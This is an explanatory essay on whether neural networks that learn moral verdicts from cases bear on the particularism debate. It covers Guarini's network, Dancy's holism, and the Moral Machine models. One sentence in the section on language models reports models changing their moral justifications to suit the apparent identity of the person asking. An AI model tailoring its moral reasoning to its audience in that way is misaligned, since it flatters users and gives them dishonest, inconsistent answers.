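In one dimension, the Mahalanobis distance is the ordinary distance to a group's average divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose the permissible cases average 0 with a standard deviation of 4, and the impermissible ones average 10 with a standard deviation of 1. A case at 6 is 4 away from the impermissible average and 6 away from the permissible one. But its Mahalanobis distances are 4/1 = 4 and 6/4 = 1.5, so by this measure it is closer to the permissible group. A value of 6 is much less unusual for a permissible case than for an impermissible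 one.

C's distance from the permissible average was about 6, and its distance from the impermissible average was larger. These distances grow with the number of dimensions, and the average squared distance of a group's members from their own average equals that number. So if Guarini used all 24 dimensions, a typical permissible case was about 4.9 (the square root of 24) from the permissible average, and C was only a little further away.

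Guarini explains that the network can place a case near the permissible ones and still classify it as impermissible because it has two sets of weights. The weights leading into the hidden layer determine where a case is placed, and those leading from the hidden layer to the output determine the verdict. In both sets, killing counts towards "impermissible" and freedom from a burden counts towards "permissible", but freedom counts for more than killing in the hidden layer and for less at the output.

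A made-up example with two hidden dimensions shows that this is consistent. In it, the permissible cases average (−1, 2) and the impermissible cases average (1, −2). Both groups have a standard deviation of 1 in each dimension, with no correlation, so Mahalanobis distance is the same as ordinary distance. The output unit uses only the first number and classifies a case as impermissible if that number is above zero. Killing moves a case from (0, 0) by (1.3, −0.5), and freedom from a burden moves it by (−1, 2).

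| Features | Point | Distance to permissible average | Distance to impermissible average | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Killing only | (1.3, −0.5) | 3.4 | 1.5 | impermissible |
| Freedom only | (−1, 2) | 0 | 4.5 | permissible |
| Killing and freedom | (0.3, 1.5) | 1.4 | 3.6 | impermissible |

The case with both features is much closer to the permissible average when both numbers are counted, but the output depends only on the first number, which is 0.3, so the verdict is "impermissible". Similarly, a student with excellent marks in every subject except maths may resemble the students who pass, but still fail if maths is required.

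Guarini thinks something similar could happen in people. Someone who opposes abortion after rape hears about the violinist, feels that the cases are alike, and changes their verdict because they can't point to a difference that justifies treating them differently. Perhaps an argument from analogy can succeed on a case that is classified as impermissible but lies near the permissible ones. The case's position might even help explain why a person would reason from the settled violinist case to the abortion case, which lies on the wrong side of the boundary.

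The measurement behind this appealing idea doesn't quite match Thomson's argument. She compares abortion with one case, whereas the reported distances are from C to the averages of whole groups. A case can be close to a group's average without being close to any given member. *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition* (Guarini, 2010) treats analogies as comparisons along several dimensions at once, and comparing C with the violinist case along each dimension would test the idea more directly. There is also no evidence yet that people judge similarity by Mahalanobis distance. Guarini says he knows of no experiments on which measure people use for moral cases, and he is willing to replace his if a better one turns up.

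The choice of measure matters for the result about C. Because the distance is divided by the spread, the measure favours more varied groups. If the permissible cases were more varied, that alone could bring C closer to them. The spread is also hard to estimate. In 24 dimensions a covariance matrix has 300 different entries, and with 326 cases in total, at least one of the two groups has no more than 163 cases from which to estimate them.

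### Does killing count separately?

The explanation of C assumes that killing and freedom from a burden contribute separately to the verdict. The network may instead respond to "killing to get free of a burden" as a single unit.

Guarini tested the parts one at a time. He gave the network "Jill kills Jack" with no motive or consequence, which it had never received as a training case, and the output was impermissible. Then he replaced the action with a code that the network had never seen, as a kind of blank:

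Jill _____ Jack and freedom from imposed burden results.

This time the output was "permissible". So killing on its own seems to count against an act, and freedom from a burden seems to count in its favour.

The blank is a clever idea, but the network still processes it as eight numbers, like the code for any other phrase. If those numbers happened to be closer to the code for "allows to die" than to the code for "kills", the test would present a slightly altered version of the violinist case, and the output would be "permissible" for that reason. Repeating the test with many different blanks would show whether this matters.

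Even if both tests are right, they don't rule out the single-unit explanation. Killing and freedom from a burden could contribute separately when they occur apart but fuse when they occur together. Guarini replies that fusion would leave the arrangement of the hidden layer unexplained. A case reliably lies further to the right when killing is added and further to the left when freedom is added. If C were an indivisible whole that counts as impermissible, it is hard to see why it would lie nearer to the permissible cases than to killings for money or revenge.

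Guarini therefore describes the network in terms of *contributory standards*, principles that say whether a feature counts for or against an act without settling the overall verdict. In the weak version he uses, a feature always counts in the same direction, but how much it counts can vary from case to case. The standards are implicit in the network's weights, not stored as sentences such as "killing counts against an act", so a person has to put them into words. The philosopher Jonathan Dancy had suggested that networks might learn right and wrong without such standards, and Guarini offers his own results partly as evidence against that.

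Guarini also considers whether the numbers of cases could explain C's position. If most training cases with freedom from a burden had been permissible, the phrase might pull any case towards the permissible group for purely statistical reasons. He answers that killing and letting die had equal numbers of such cases, with four each in training and 33 each in testing. This deals with one phrase, but C also includes freedom from being bedridden and freedom from an invasion of privacy. In the companion paper, he partly attributes C's position to the network having trained on many cases with these phrases, many of them permissible. His answer would be stronger if the numbers were balanced for all three phrases.

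### What the phrases and labels had already settled

Guarini calls the network a "crude, simplistic, toy-like approximation" of fast, unreflective judgement. He defends simple models as clear enough to criticise. It can be hard to tell what a philosopher means by saying that two cases "fit together", whereas distances between lists of numbers can be compared directly.

The clearest limit is that he chose the 18 phrases and the labels in advance. The phrases "out of revenge" and "in self-defence" already pick out what most people would look for in a real killing, so the network never had to find the morally important facts among the unimportant ones. It also could not use a consideration that no phrase expresses, such as autonomy. If he had labelled killing to escape a burden as permissible, the network would presumably have learned that instead.

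The held-out cases also closely resemble the training cases. They are new combinations of the same phrases, in the same order of people, action, motives and consequences. If every combination of the six motives and eight consequences were allowed, there would be 2¹⁴ = 16,384 combinations for each choice of agent and action, or 65,536 possible cases in total. Many of these would make no sense, but the network's 326 cases are still a small sample, and all of them come from one very restricted language. Success on the held-out cases is therefore little evidence that the network could judge a case described in ordinary words.

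The verdicts may not even need a hidden layer. One additive score, in which a positive total means "permissible", reproduces the verdict on every individual case described above, including the test with the blank. In this score, killing counts −3, letting die −1, freedom from an imposed burden +2, the other two freedoms in C +0.25 each, money and revenge −3 each, and self-defence, defending the innocent and saving many lives +4 each. C then totals −3 + 2 + 0.25 + 0.25 = −0.5, which is impermissible. Letting someone die to escape a burden totals −1 + 2 = +1, which is permissible. The score might fail on some of the other cases, but neither 2013 paper compares the network with such a score.

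Finally, the patterns in the hidden layer are correlations. Cases with killing lie further to the right on the first component, but the phrases in these cases often occur together, so a case's position doesn't show which phrase moved it. A better test would be to replace "kills" with "allows to die", or the reverse, in each of the 326 cases, change nothing else, and measure how far and in which direction the case moves. If killing always moved a case towards "impermissible", whatever the motives and consequences, that would be direct evidence for a contributory standard. If it sometimes moved a case the other way, Guarini's description would need an exception.

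## Do such networks show that moral judgement needs no principles?

Philosophers disagree about whether good moral judgement needs principles, and about how many exceptions a principle can have before it stops being worth calling a principle. *Generalism* is the view that moral judgement depends on moral principles, and *particularism* is the view that it doesn't. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, Dancy, the best-known particularist, allows that some moral principles may be true, but he thinks they are at best crutches that a person with good moral judgement wouldn't need. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, the main motivation for this view is that principles commonly have exceptions, and it isn't unusual for the exceptions to have exceptions.

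Neural networks became relevant to this dispute because they learn from cases without being given a principle. If cases are enough for a network to learn moral judgement, perhaps they are enough for people too.

### Total and contributory standards

"Killing is wrong" can be read as a *total standard* or a *contributory standard*. A total standard has no exceptions, so if we know that Jack killed Jill, we can deduce that he did wrong, whatever else we learn about the case. A contributory standard does not settle the verdict by itself, so the killing may still be permissible overall if Jack acted in self-defence.

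Total standards have trouble with moral conflict. Suppose "breaking a promise is wrong" and "saving a life is right" are both total standards. You have promised to meet a friend for lunch, and on the way you see a child drowning. Saving her would be both wrong and right overall, which is impossible, so one of the standards must be false. Dancy objects that people often have real reasons on both sides, and that a morality made of several total standards leaves no room for this. Contributory standards allow for such conflict, because the broken promise can count against the rescue without making it wrong.

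A classifier's weights are a natural way to write down contributory standards. The weight of 10 for harm in the first stair-case score expresses a strong standard, because it fixes both the direction and the amount of harm's contribution. Guarini uses weak standards, which fix only the direction.

Dancy rejects even the weak kind, because he is a holist about reasons. If something looks red to you, that is normally a reason to believe it is red. But if you have taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue, the same appearance is a reason to believe the thing is blue. The appearance now supports the opposite conclusion, which is different from being outweighed by stronger evidence. Dancy thinks reasons for action work the same way. That an act is illegal usually counts against it, but it can count in its favour if the point is to protest against a law that intrudes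 on private life.

### The pattern argument

The philosophers Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith argue against particularism in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000). They point out that our moral judgement of an act changes as we are given further plain descriptions of what happened. We learn that someone broke a promise and judge that she did wrong. Then we learn that she had to break it to save a life, so we decide she did right. Then we learn that many more people died as a result, and we return to our original verdict.

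Adults can show a child who is learning the word "wrong" only a limited number of cases, yet she goes on to use the word for acts that nobody has shown her. Jackson, Pettit and Smith argue that she couldn't do this if wrong acts had no pattern in common. The shapelessness thesis is the view that they have none, or at least none that we could describe in non-moral terms. The philosopher Peter Tsu partly defends it in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience* (2013).

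A learner can work out the labels of new cases only if the labels follow a pattern. With four yes-or-no features, there are 16 possible cases. Suppose a teacher labels each case by tossing a coin and shows a learner 12 of them. Those 12 labels are no evidence about the other four, so whatever verdicts the learner gives, it will get two of the four right on average, which is no better than guessing.

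Anyone who reliably judges new cases has found a pattern, but not necessarily a principle. Dancy argues along these lines in *Can a Particularist Learn the Difference Between Right and Wrong?* (1999), published a year before the essay by Jackson and his colleagues. He accepts that he has to explain how people acquire moral concepts, but denies that this requires similarities between cases that only a generalist can accept. He suggests that neural networks might show how the learning works. A network follows rules, such as the formula for adjusting its weights, but as Guarini notes, these are not moral rules.

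Dancy compares moral knowledge with knowing the word "and". People who know the word can use it to join two statements, but they also understand "two and two make four" and "the smoke rose higher and higher". He thinks they know a range of contributions that "and" can make to a sentence, and that these contributions share no core meaning. Likewise, people who understand cruelty know a range of differences it can make to an act.

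This is a good reply to anyone who thinks learners need a rule stated in words. It is a weaker defence of shapelessness, because a network that succeeds on held-out cases has found something they have in common. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) separates two versions of the shapelessness thesis. The modest version is only that the meaning of a moral word doesn't include any descriptive pattern. The argument from learning threatens only the strong version, which is that the acts themselves have no such pattern.

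Jackson, Pettit and Smith also defend a rule-based model of moral perception against neural networks. Tsu, in *Is Moral Perception Essentially Rule-Governed?*, objects that their model can't explain why some examples of a kind are more typical than others. That would be a serious problem for all-or-nothing rules, but rules can allow for degrees. The additive score for the stair cases is a rule, and it rates Carl's deliberate push as a clearer wrong than a half-voluntary one.

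### How one feature changes another

Philosophers have names for the ways in which one feature can affect what another contributes:

| Role | Effect on another feature | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Enabler | lets it count | You promised freely, so your promise is a reason to act |
| Disabler | stops it counting | Keeping the promise has become impossible, so breaking it doesn't count against you |
| Amplifier | makes it count for more | A bank robber planned the killing of the tellers in advance |
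| Attenuator | makes it count for less | Someone killed to defend their own life |

An enabler allows something else to count as a reason without being a reason itself. If you promised to help a friend move house, the promise is a reason to carry her sofa. The promise wouldn't count if someone had forced you to make it, but the fact that nobody did is not a further reason to carry the sofa.

The same feature can matter in different ways in different cases. Guarini suggests that planning makes killing by the bank robber worse, but that careful planning may make killing by an invaded country less bad if the aim of the planning is to stay within the laws of war.

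The product rule for the stair cases, 10vh − 5, already contains two enablers, since harm counts only if the act was voluntary and voluntariness counts only if there was harm. The rule fits on one line even though each feature's effect depends entirely on the other.

Generalists similarly argue against Dancy that, even if holism is true, the interactions between features might follow a finite pattern that somebody could write down. Dancy replies that any principles would then be "cosmic accidents". That seems wrong about the product rule, because it is no accident that we excuse people for harm they couldn't help.

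Dancy's better reply is that the list of conditions may never end. A promise is a reason to act unless the act is immoral, unless someone forced you to promise, and so on. He adds that a complete list would guarantee that there is a reason to act, but the reason itself would still be the promise.

Guarini calls a list *surveyable* if it is short enough to serve as a premise in someone's reasoning. He thinks a weak contributory standard can still hold when an endless list of amplifiers and attenuators can change how much a feature counts, because the standard doesn't specify an amount. An endless list of enablers and disablers is a more serious problem, because then nobody can say when the feature counts at all.

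A feature's direction is also hard to find. The obvious test is to ask how the feature would count if nothing else were relevant, and Guarini did something like this when he gave his network "Jill kills Jack" with no motive or consequence. Dancy objects that such tests are like working out what a footballer contributed to a win by imagining the match with nobody else on the pitch. Guarini answers by removing only the other features that count for or against the act and leaving the enablers and disablers in place. This works only if no feature belongs to both groups. Freedom from an imposed burden might well belong to both, if it counted in favour of an act and also stopped the killing from counting against it.

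### From atomism to ultra holism

Guarini arranges the possible views by how much a feature's contribution depends on the rest of the case. Here they are for killing, with the dependence increasing down the table:

| View | What killing contributes |
|---|---|
| Atomism | It always counts against an act, by the same amount |
| Weak contributory standard | It always counts against an act, but the amount varies |
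| Weak standard with enablers and disablers | It counts against an act except under listed conditions |
| Moderate holism | It counts against an act by default, but the context can cancel or reverse this |
| Extreme holism | It has no default direction, and counts for or against only in a context |
| Ultra holism | It contributes nothing separately, because only the whole case counts |

Dancy is a moderate holist. "Ultra holism" is Guarini's own name for the strongest view, which underlies the suggestion that his network treated killing to escape a burden as a single unit.

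Guarini's cases use 14 motives and consequences. An additive score for these needs 14 weights and a bias. Giving each pair of features its own weight adds 91 more, and a feature can then count in favour when it appears with one feature and against when it appears with another. Weights for each group of three add another 364. If every group of any size has a weight, there are 16,383 weights and a bias, which is one number for each of the 16,384 combinations of features. Such a score can fit any labels, so the labels on some cases place no limit on the verdicts for the rest.

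### Would a learner without defaults be a lookup table?

Guarini argues that extreme holists can't explain how anyone judges a new case. Suppose a learner has seen killing count against an act of revenge and saving many lives count in favour of a rescue, and must now judge someone who kills to save many lives. On the extreme view, the earlier cases are no guide to how either feature counts here. The learner would have to store a separate verdict for every case, like a lookup table, and would have nothing to apply to a case that wasn't in the table. If the learner does assume that killing still counts against an act and saving lives still counts in favour, it is using defaults, and the view becomes moderate holism.

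Ultra holism has an even bigger problem, because if cases have no parts that matter, no case can be more similar to a second case than to a third. Guarini compares them to the corners of an equilateral triangle, which are all the same distance apart.

This argument shows that a learner must carry something from old cases to new ones, but it doesn't have to be a default direction for each feature. For example, when a staircase light has a switch at each end, neither switch has a fixed "on" position, because the effect of each position depends on the other switch. People still learn quickly how the light works. Ten such switches would have 1,024 combined settings, and anyone who knew that every flip changes the light could work out the result of each setting from one observation. But that knowledge is a rule without exceptions, so the example doesn't help the particularist's case.

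A learner could also just compare cases. Suppose it has stored two labelled cases:

- killing out of revenge: impermissible
- killing in self-defence, with many lives saved: permissible

The new case is killing in self-defence, with no other consequences. It differs from the revenge case in two features and from the other case in only one, so the learner copies that case's verdict, "permissible". Guarini says that using similarity in this way amounts to applying the favouring and disfavouring tendencies of features. But this learner only counts differences and doesn't record whether a feature counts for or against an act. It will do well only if similar cases usually have the same verdict, so it still relies on a regularity, though a looser one than a contributory standard.

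Dancy similarly thinks that we learn from past cases what to look out for, without being forced to a verdict on the new case. Nate Jackson (2016) reports that Dancy thinks of cases as supplying a "checklist" of features that might matter. Jackson doubts that this explains how thinking about cases can lead people to appreciate something new. A checklist would also be too little for a classifier, because a network couldn't reach a verdict if it represented only that killing might matter and not whether it counts for or against an act.

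### Default reasons and the cave cases

Dancy was aware of this problem, and Guarini thinks it is part of why Dancy introduced *default reasons*. A default reason comes with a direction, which the context can change. For example, if pain is bad in some case, nothing further has to explain why, but if it isn't bad, something about the case must explain why not.

Defaults are a good answer to the lookup-table argument. A learner that has them can judge a new case of killing, and can also learn that the default sometimes fails. Other philosophers compare such moral generalisations to "tigers have stripes", which is true and useful although a few tigers have none. Accepting defaults also brings Dancy and Guarini close together, since both now allow a feature to have a direction, counting for or against an act. They still disagree about whether anyone can list the conditions under which that direction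 holds.

Guarini uses three cases to argue against the explanation test. In each, a large man accidentally gets stuck in the mouth of a cave, blocking the only way out for the many people inside. In Case 1, they can escape only by killing him, and they do. In Case 2, they can escape by wounding him gravely but not fatally. In Case 3, they ask him to make a little effort, and he clears the way with no injuries.

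Guarini thinks that Case 1 is morally more like Case 2 than like Case 3. Someone might argue that if wounding the man is permissible, then perhaps killing him is too. It would be almost perverse to argue that killing him is permissible because asking him to make an effort is. Made-up numbers show what Guarini concludes from this. Let saving everyone count +4, killing −3 and grave wounding −2:

| Case | Killing still counts | Saving lives cancels killing |
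|---|---|---|
| 1: they kill him | 4 − 3 = 1 | 4 |
| 2: they wound him | 4 − 2 = 2 | 4 − 2 = 2 |
| 3: they ask him | 4 | 4 |

In the middle column, Case 1 is closer to Case 2, as it should be. In the last column, killing the man gets the same score as asking him politely. If saving lives cancelled the wounding as well, all three cases would score 4. So killing still seems to count against the act in Case 1, even if saving everyone outweighs it.

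That conclusion is plausible, but it doesn't refute Dancy. As Guarini admits, a moderate holist can agree that killing keeps its default direction in Case 1. Even someone who thinks that killing stops counting there can reply that Cases 1 and 2 are alike in a way that Case 3 isn't, whatever the scores are. Both leave a man badly hurt, and the hurt would have counted heavily in both if there had been another way out.

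Guarini objects to the explanation test because some of his colleagues think killing is neutralised in Case 1 and ask him to explain why it isn't. A default reason that works in the default way shouldn't need explaining. But explaining why something is so is different from convincing someone that it is. If a car's brakes fail, something must have caused the failure, whereas working brakes need no special cause. After a crash, the owner may still want evidence that the brakes work. Dancy can likewise say that killing in the cave works as a reason in the default way and so needs no explanation, even if Guarini's colleagues still need convincing that it does.

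### Does a principle have to be something people can state?

A trained network is a fixed function from cases to verdicts. Anyone could turn Guarini's network into an exceptionless rule for every case it can read by printing out its weights and adding instructions for using them. In this sense the network follows a total standard, as even a lookup table does.

Most philosophers accept that two acts can't differ morally without differing in some non-moral way, which seems to guarantee that some exceptionless generalisation about right and wrong exists. According to the longer Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, both sides of the debate over moral principles generally agree that such generalisations aren't principles. They may be enormous lists full of irrelevant facts, and they don't explain why anything is wrong.

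It's harder to say whether a regularity such as "killing moves a case towards impermissible" would count as a principle if it held in a network but had too many exceptions to list. The same entry distinguishes principles that guide decisions from principles that explain why acts are right or wrong. "Buy low and sell high" explains what success in the stock market is, but it is nearly useless as advice. "Have a diversified portfolio" is better advice. A regularity that nobody can state can't guide anyone's deliberation, but it might still explain a network's verdicts.

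People also need principles they can state when they have to settle a moral problem together. The philosopher Andy Clark argues on these grounds that neural networks don't make moral rules marginal. Tsu agrees, but thinks that the rules Clark has in mind only summarise judgements and are too weak to undermine particularism.

In *Mind, morals, and reasons*, Guarini (1996) argued that moral knowledge may be general without taking the form of exceptionless rules. His later paper describes how this might work. Features might have strong tendencies to count in certain directions, and nobody could master the similarity space without such tendencies, but no surveyable list could cover all the conditions under which they hold. The need for general tendencies would favour generalism, while the lack of a surveyable list would favour particularism. Guarini says he hasn't shown this to be true of people,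 and he sees no reason to think it true of his network.

The possibility also weakens one objection to Dancy's particularism. Marrone (2021), in *A particularistic moral mind*, argues that particularism can't explain why people's moral behaviour is so regular and why others can rely on it. But a trained network gives the same verdict on the same case every time without using an explicit principle. Regular behaviour needs regular causes, but these might be nothing like a principle the person accepts.

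### A pattern in morality or in the labels

Suppose Hugh labels 10,000 cases and condemns everything that happens on a Tuesday. A network that receives the day of the week as a feature will soon predict his labels on held-out cases perfectly, but the pattern it has found exists only in Hugh's labels.

Jackson, Pettit and Smith could reply that their argument concerns people who understand the word "wrong", and that Hugh doesn't. If competent speakers agree about new cases, their use of the word does have a pattern, but this shows a pattern in morality only if their verdicts are mostly correct.

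Language models raise the same problem. *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models* (2024) finds that models answer moral questions as if nearly stable principles guided them, but warns that the similarity between models probably reflects the norms in the text they learned from. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) describes earlier work that recovered broad moral categories from a model's hidden activity with a simple linear calculation. This suggests that a network can learn moral regularities that nobody taught it explicitly. But the paper also mentions models that change their moral justifications to suit the apparent identity of the person asking, and a regularity of that kind is a poor candidate for a moral principle.

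Failure would be just as hard to interpret. A network might do badly on held-out cases because right and wrong have no pattern, because it had too few training cases, or because it lacked an important feature.

### What an experiment could settle

Guarini credits Dancy with treating the claim that people can learn right from wrong without generalities as partly empirical. Guarini's network already settles a small part of it, since nobody gave the network an explicit principle.

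A researcher could use invented labels to test whether a learner needs features with mostly stable directions, which is still an open question. One set of labels would come from a rule in which each feature always counts in the same direction. In three other sets, the context would reverse a tenth, a quarter or half of the features. The researcher would train the same kind of network on each set and record how many labelled cases it needed to get 95% of the held-out cases right. If that number rose steeply as more features reversed, a learner with limited experience would need features that mostly keep their directions. The researcher would also need to repeat the experiment with different kinds of network, since one built to look for reversals might not need many more cases to learn them.

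The results would apply to people only if people learn in a relevantly similar way. Guarini doesn't claim that his network is biologically realistic.

New kinds of case would be a harder test. Some generalists argue that a wise person can judge a full range of unfamiliar situations, and that this is possible only if a finite set of reasons and defeaters works in regular ways. Some of their critics answer that moral wisdom is a skill, which can fail in entirely new circumstances. Networks that judge ordinary accidents well and then condemn Gus for his seizure fit the critics' description of a skill, but they don't show that human wisdom has the same limits.

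No experiment of this kind could show whether acts are wrong because of principles. Dancy and a generalist could agree about all three cave cases, and about every weight in a network that reproduced their verdicts, and still disagree about why killing the man counts against the act. The generalist could say it counts because of a principle about killing, and Dancy could say it counts because of what the act does to the man.

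## Do networks predict moral choices better than simple weighted features?

The Moral Machine has enough data to compare networks directly with additive scores. Networks predict its participants' choices only slightly better, and only when trained on a very large number of choices.

*Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths, 2019) uses about 15.2 million of these choices. In each one, a participant decides which of two groups of pedestrians an empty self-driving car should spare. The groups are made up of 20 kinds of character, including girls, doctors, criminals, dogs and cats. The label is the participant's choice.

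### Three ways to score a group

The *utilitarian* model gives each kind of character a value and adds up the values in each group:

v = Σ uᵢlᵢ

Here uᵢ is the value of character type i, and lᵢ is the number of those characters in the group. The model turns the two totals into a probability:

probability of saving the left group = e^(v_left) / (e^(v_left) + e^(v_right))

This is the sigmoid function from the stair cases, applied to the difference v_left − v_right. Suppose a girl is worth 1 and an old woman 0.4 (these values are made up). If the girl is on the left and the old woman on the right, the difference is 0.6, and the probability of saving the girl is about 0.65. Adding a man to both groups doesn't change this probability, because his value cancels.

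The model is only loosely "utilitarian", since it assigns a doctor a higher value than a homeless man if participants value the doctor more. In a preliminary version of the study, Agrawal and colleagues also tested a model that gave every character the same value. It predicted 57.1% of choices correctly, compared with 73.2% for the model with fitted values.

The *deontological* model ignores who the pedestrians are and looks only at two principles:

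v = Σ λₘfₘ

Here fₘ is 1 if principle m applies to the group and 0 if it doesn't, and λₘ is the strength of the principle. A group loses points if the car has to swerve to save it, and also if its members are crossing illegally. The *hybrid* model adds the two scores together:

v = Σ uᵢlᵢ + Σ λₘfₘ

It has 22 adjustable numbers, one for each kind of character and one for each principle.

Of the network's 42 inputs, 20 describe the characters on the left, 20 describe those on the right, one gives the side the car is heading for, and one gives the crossing signal. The hybrid model uses the same facts, but the network's three hidden layers of 32 units can combine them in almost any way. The network can even give a girl on the left a different value from a girl on the right.

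Agrawal and colleagues trained each model on about 80% of the dilemmas and tested it on the rest:

| Model | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Deontological | 0.630 | 0.631 |
| Utilitarian | 0.719 | 0.779 |
| Hybrid | 0.756 | 0.814 |
| Network | 0.768 | 0.833 |
| Table lookup | 0.804 | 0.890 |

AUC (area under the curve) measures how well a model ranks choices. If we pick at random one choice that saved the left group and one that saved the right group, the AUC is the chance that the model gave "left" a higher probability for the first choice than for the second.

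The network gets 12 more choices in every thousand right than the hybrid model, a small gain for more than 3,000 parameters. The Akaike information criterion (AIC), a common way to compare models of different sizes, penalises a model for each parameter. This penalty doesn't grow with the amount of data, so it is negligible over millions of choices, and the network scores better on AIC too.

With less data, the network predicts worse than the simple models. In the preliminary version, the simple models did well with about as many choices as a large laboratory experiment collects, and the network overtook them only at around 100,000 choices. *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (Ho and Griffiths, 2021) describes a similar pattern in choices between gambles. When a competition provided only 90 pairs of gambles for training, models written by psychologists and economists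 tended to beat standard machine learning. With about 10,000 pairs, an unconstrained network beat every existing theory, but a mixture of the classic theories did equally well with far less data.

### How good could a prediction be?

No model could predict every choice from the dilemma alone, because people disagree. If 70% of participants save the girl, a model that always answers "girl" is right 70% of the time, and no other answer does better.

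The table lookup in the last row applies this idea to every dilemma by predicting whatever most participants chose. Its score is too high because it predicts the same choices it counted, whereas the other models predicted new ones.

For example, suppose a dilemma divides people evenly and three of them answer it. All three agree a quarter of the time, and the lookup then scores 100%. Otherwise they split two to one, and it scores 67%. Its average score is therefore 75%, although nobody could predict the next person's answer more than 50% of the time. The error shrinks as more people answer each dilemma, but some dilemmas in the Moral Machine had far fewer answers than others.

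The best score possible from these 42 inputs is therefore probably between the network's 0.768 and the lookup's 0.804. If it is near the bottom of that range, the network captures nearly all the predictive information in the inputs. A model that also used information about the participant could score higher.

### Using the network to find missing features

In the preliminary study, the researchers used the network to find features that the additive model lacked. In the full study, they explain why they compared the additive model with the network rather than directly with people's choices.

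Let f be the true share of people who would save the left group in some dilemma, y the share in the data, and g the additive model's prediction. If the noise in y has variance σ², then

average of (y − g)² = average of (f − g)² + σ²

The first term on the right is the error worth fixing, and the second is noise that no model can remove. Now let n be the network's prediction and compare g with that instead:

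average of (n − g)² = average of [(f − g)² + 2(f − g)(n − f) + (n − f)²]

The last two terms depend on how far the network is from the truth. If they add up to less than σ², the network is a better guide to the additive model's mistakes than the data are. Nobody can check this directly because f is unknown. Agrawal and colleagues assumed that they had enough data once the network predicted choices better than the additive model did.

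The additive model disagreed most with the data on a dilemma in which a car is heading for a man, a woman, a girl and a male executive, and can swerve into a dog and three cats. According to the data, 99.4% of 649 participants chose to kill the four humans. The hybrid model predicted 11.5%, and the network predicted 16.8%.

The researchers found 44 similar dilemmas, with equal numbers of humans and animals and no crossing signal. In these, between 11.3% and 25.5% of participants chose to kill the humans. The researchers concluded that the 99.4% figure was noise and that changing the model to fit it would be a mistake.

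That must be right, but ordinary chance can't explain it. If the true rate is anywhere near 17%, the probability that about 645 of 649 people would independently choose to kill the humans is effectively zero. It seems more likely that there was a recording fault, or that one person or program sent the same answer hundreds of times. In another dilemma, none of the 1,124 recorded answers was to kill the left group, though the network predicted 44%. Comparing similar dilemmas is a good way to catch isolated errors like these, but it can't catch a prejudice that most participants share.

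The largest disagreements with the network were more useful. As in the preliminary study, the largest of all were dilemmas in which the additive model sacrificed a jaywalking human to save an animal. The researchers added features for such patterns in four rounds:

| Additive model | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Hybrid | 0.756 | 0.814 |
| With six contrasts, such as human against animal and old against young | 0.760 | 0.823 |
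| With further contrasts, such as pregnant women against other humans | 0.764 | 0.825 |
| With pairs of conditions | 0.764 | 0.829 |
| With groups of three conditions | 0.768 | 0.830 |

One group of three is "the dilemma is between humans and animals, the car is heading for the humans, and they are crossing illegally". With these features, the additive model was as accurate as the network, but the network still ranked choices very slightly better.

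The researchers also tried to find the features without using the network. They gave a program all the basic features and their two-way and three-way combinations, and it discarded those that made no clear difference. It kept 181 features and reached 0.758, which is worse than the first round. No combination of three features can express "all the characters on one side are human and all those on the other are animals", because that depends on every kind of character at once.

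The final model is readable in that every feature has a name and a weight. But it has more than 200 weights, and reading them one at a time can be misleading. For example, a dog's own value is 0.333 and an old woman's is only 0.264, but participants don't prefer dogs to old women. A separate feature adds 1.034 for humans when the choice is between humans and animals.

### Three follow-up experiments

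A search through millions of choices will find some patterns that arose by chance. Agrawal and colleagues therefore published predictions based on three of their findings, then tested them with about 2,000 new participants.

In the first experiment, participants chose whether to save a dog or a human, who was a criminal, a homeless man, an old man or an ordinary adult man. Depending on the crossing signal and the car's direction, between 63% and 78% saved the criminal, compared with 79% to 91% for the other humans. The researchers call this dehumanisation. They think participants don't give criminals the priority over animals that they give other humans.

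The experiment alone doesn't show this, because participants who simply gave criminals a low value would also save them less often. The model is better evidence because it already gave criminals a low value and still made mistakes in dilemmas between criminals and animals, until the researchers added a separate feature for those dilemmas.

The second experiment tested an effect that an additive model of the characters can't represent. Participants chose between saving a child and saving an old adult, and in some dilemmas each had another adult with them. The added adults' values cancel, so the model makes the same prediction with or without them. In the original data, participants also treated both versions alike, unless the child's side was crossing illegally. For example, when the car was heading for a boy who was crossing illegally, 64% of participants saved him if he was alone, but only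 52% did if he was with a man.

Agrawal and colleagues suggest that people excuse children who break the law, because children may not know they are doing wrong, but do not excuse groups that include an adult. In the new experiment, three of the four differences they predicted were statistically significant, and seven of the eight comparisons where they predicted no difference showed none. This result needs some caution, since the supplementary table gives the differences in the opposite direction from the text, perhaps because someone swapped two columns.

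The third experiment looked at whether people give pedestrians the benefit of the doubt. Without a crossing signal, nobody can tell whether a pedestrian is crossing legally, so we might expect people to save that pedestrian at a rate about halfway between the legal and illegal rates. Participants saved a woman in the car's path 55% of the time, close to her halfway value of 50%, but saved a man 14% of the time, well below his halfway value of 25%. They also gave the benefit of the doubt to athletes but not to large people.

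The network helped the researchers find this pattern, which they then tried to explain. They guess that participants look for a reason to sacrifice the person they value less, and so assume that he was crossing illegally. That is plausible, but the experiment recorded only participants' choices, not their assumptions.

### A crowd of people who each add

The data pool the choices of many people, and pooled choices can look non-additive even if each person weighs the basic features additively. The additive model improved when the researchers gave it combinations of features, but that doesn't show that individuals weigh the basic features non-additively.

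Suppose half the participants care only about age and the other half only about the law, and each gives the feature they care about a weight of 6. When the left group is younger and the groups are otherwise equal, the first half almost always save it and the second half choose at random, so about 75% of people save it. About 75% also save the left group when it is the only one crossing legally and the groups are the same age. If the left group is both younger and the only one crossing legally, nearly 100% save it. An additive score fitted to situations with no difference, only a difference in age, or only a difference in legality predicts just 90% for this case. The gap looks like an interaction between age and the law, even though each participant considers only one of them.

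The network and the additive models had no information about who made each choice, so some of the combinations in the final model may come from mixing people with different values. A researcher could check this by fitting separate weights for each participant, but that would take many more answers per person than the 13 the Moral Machine collected in a session.

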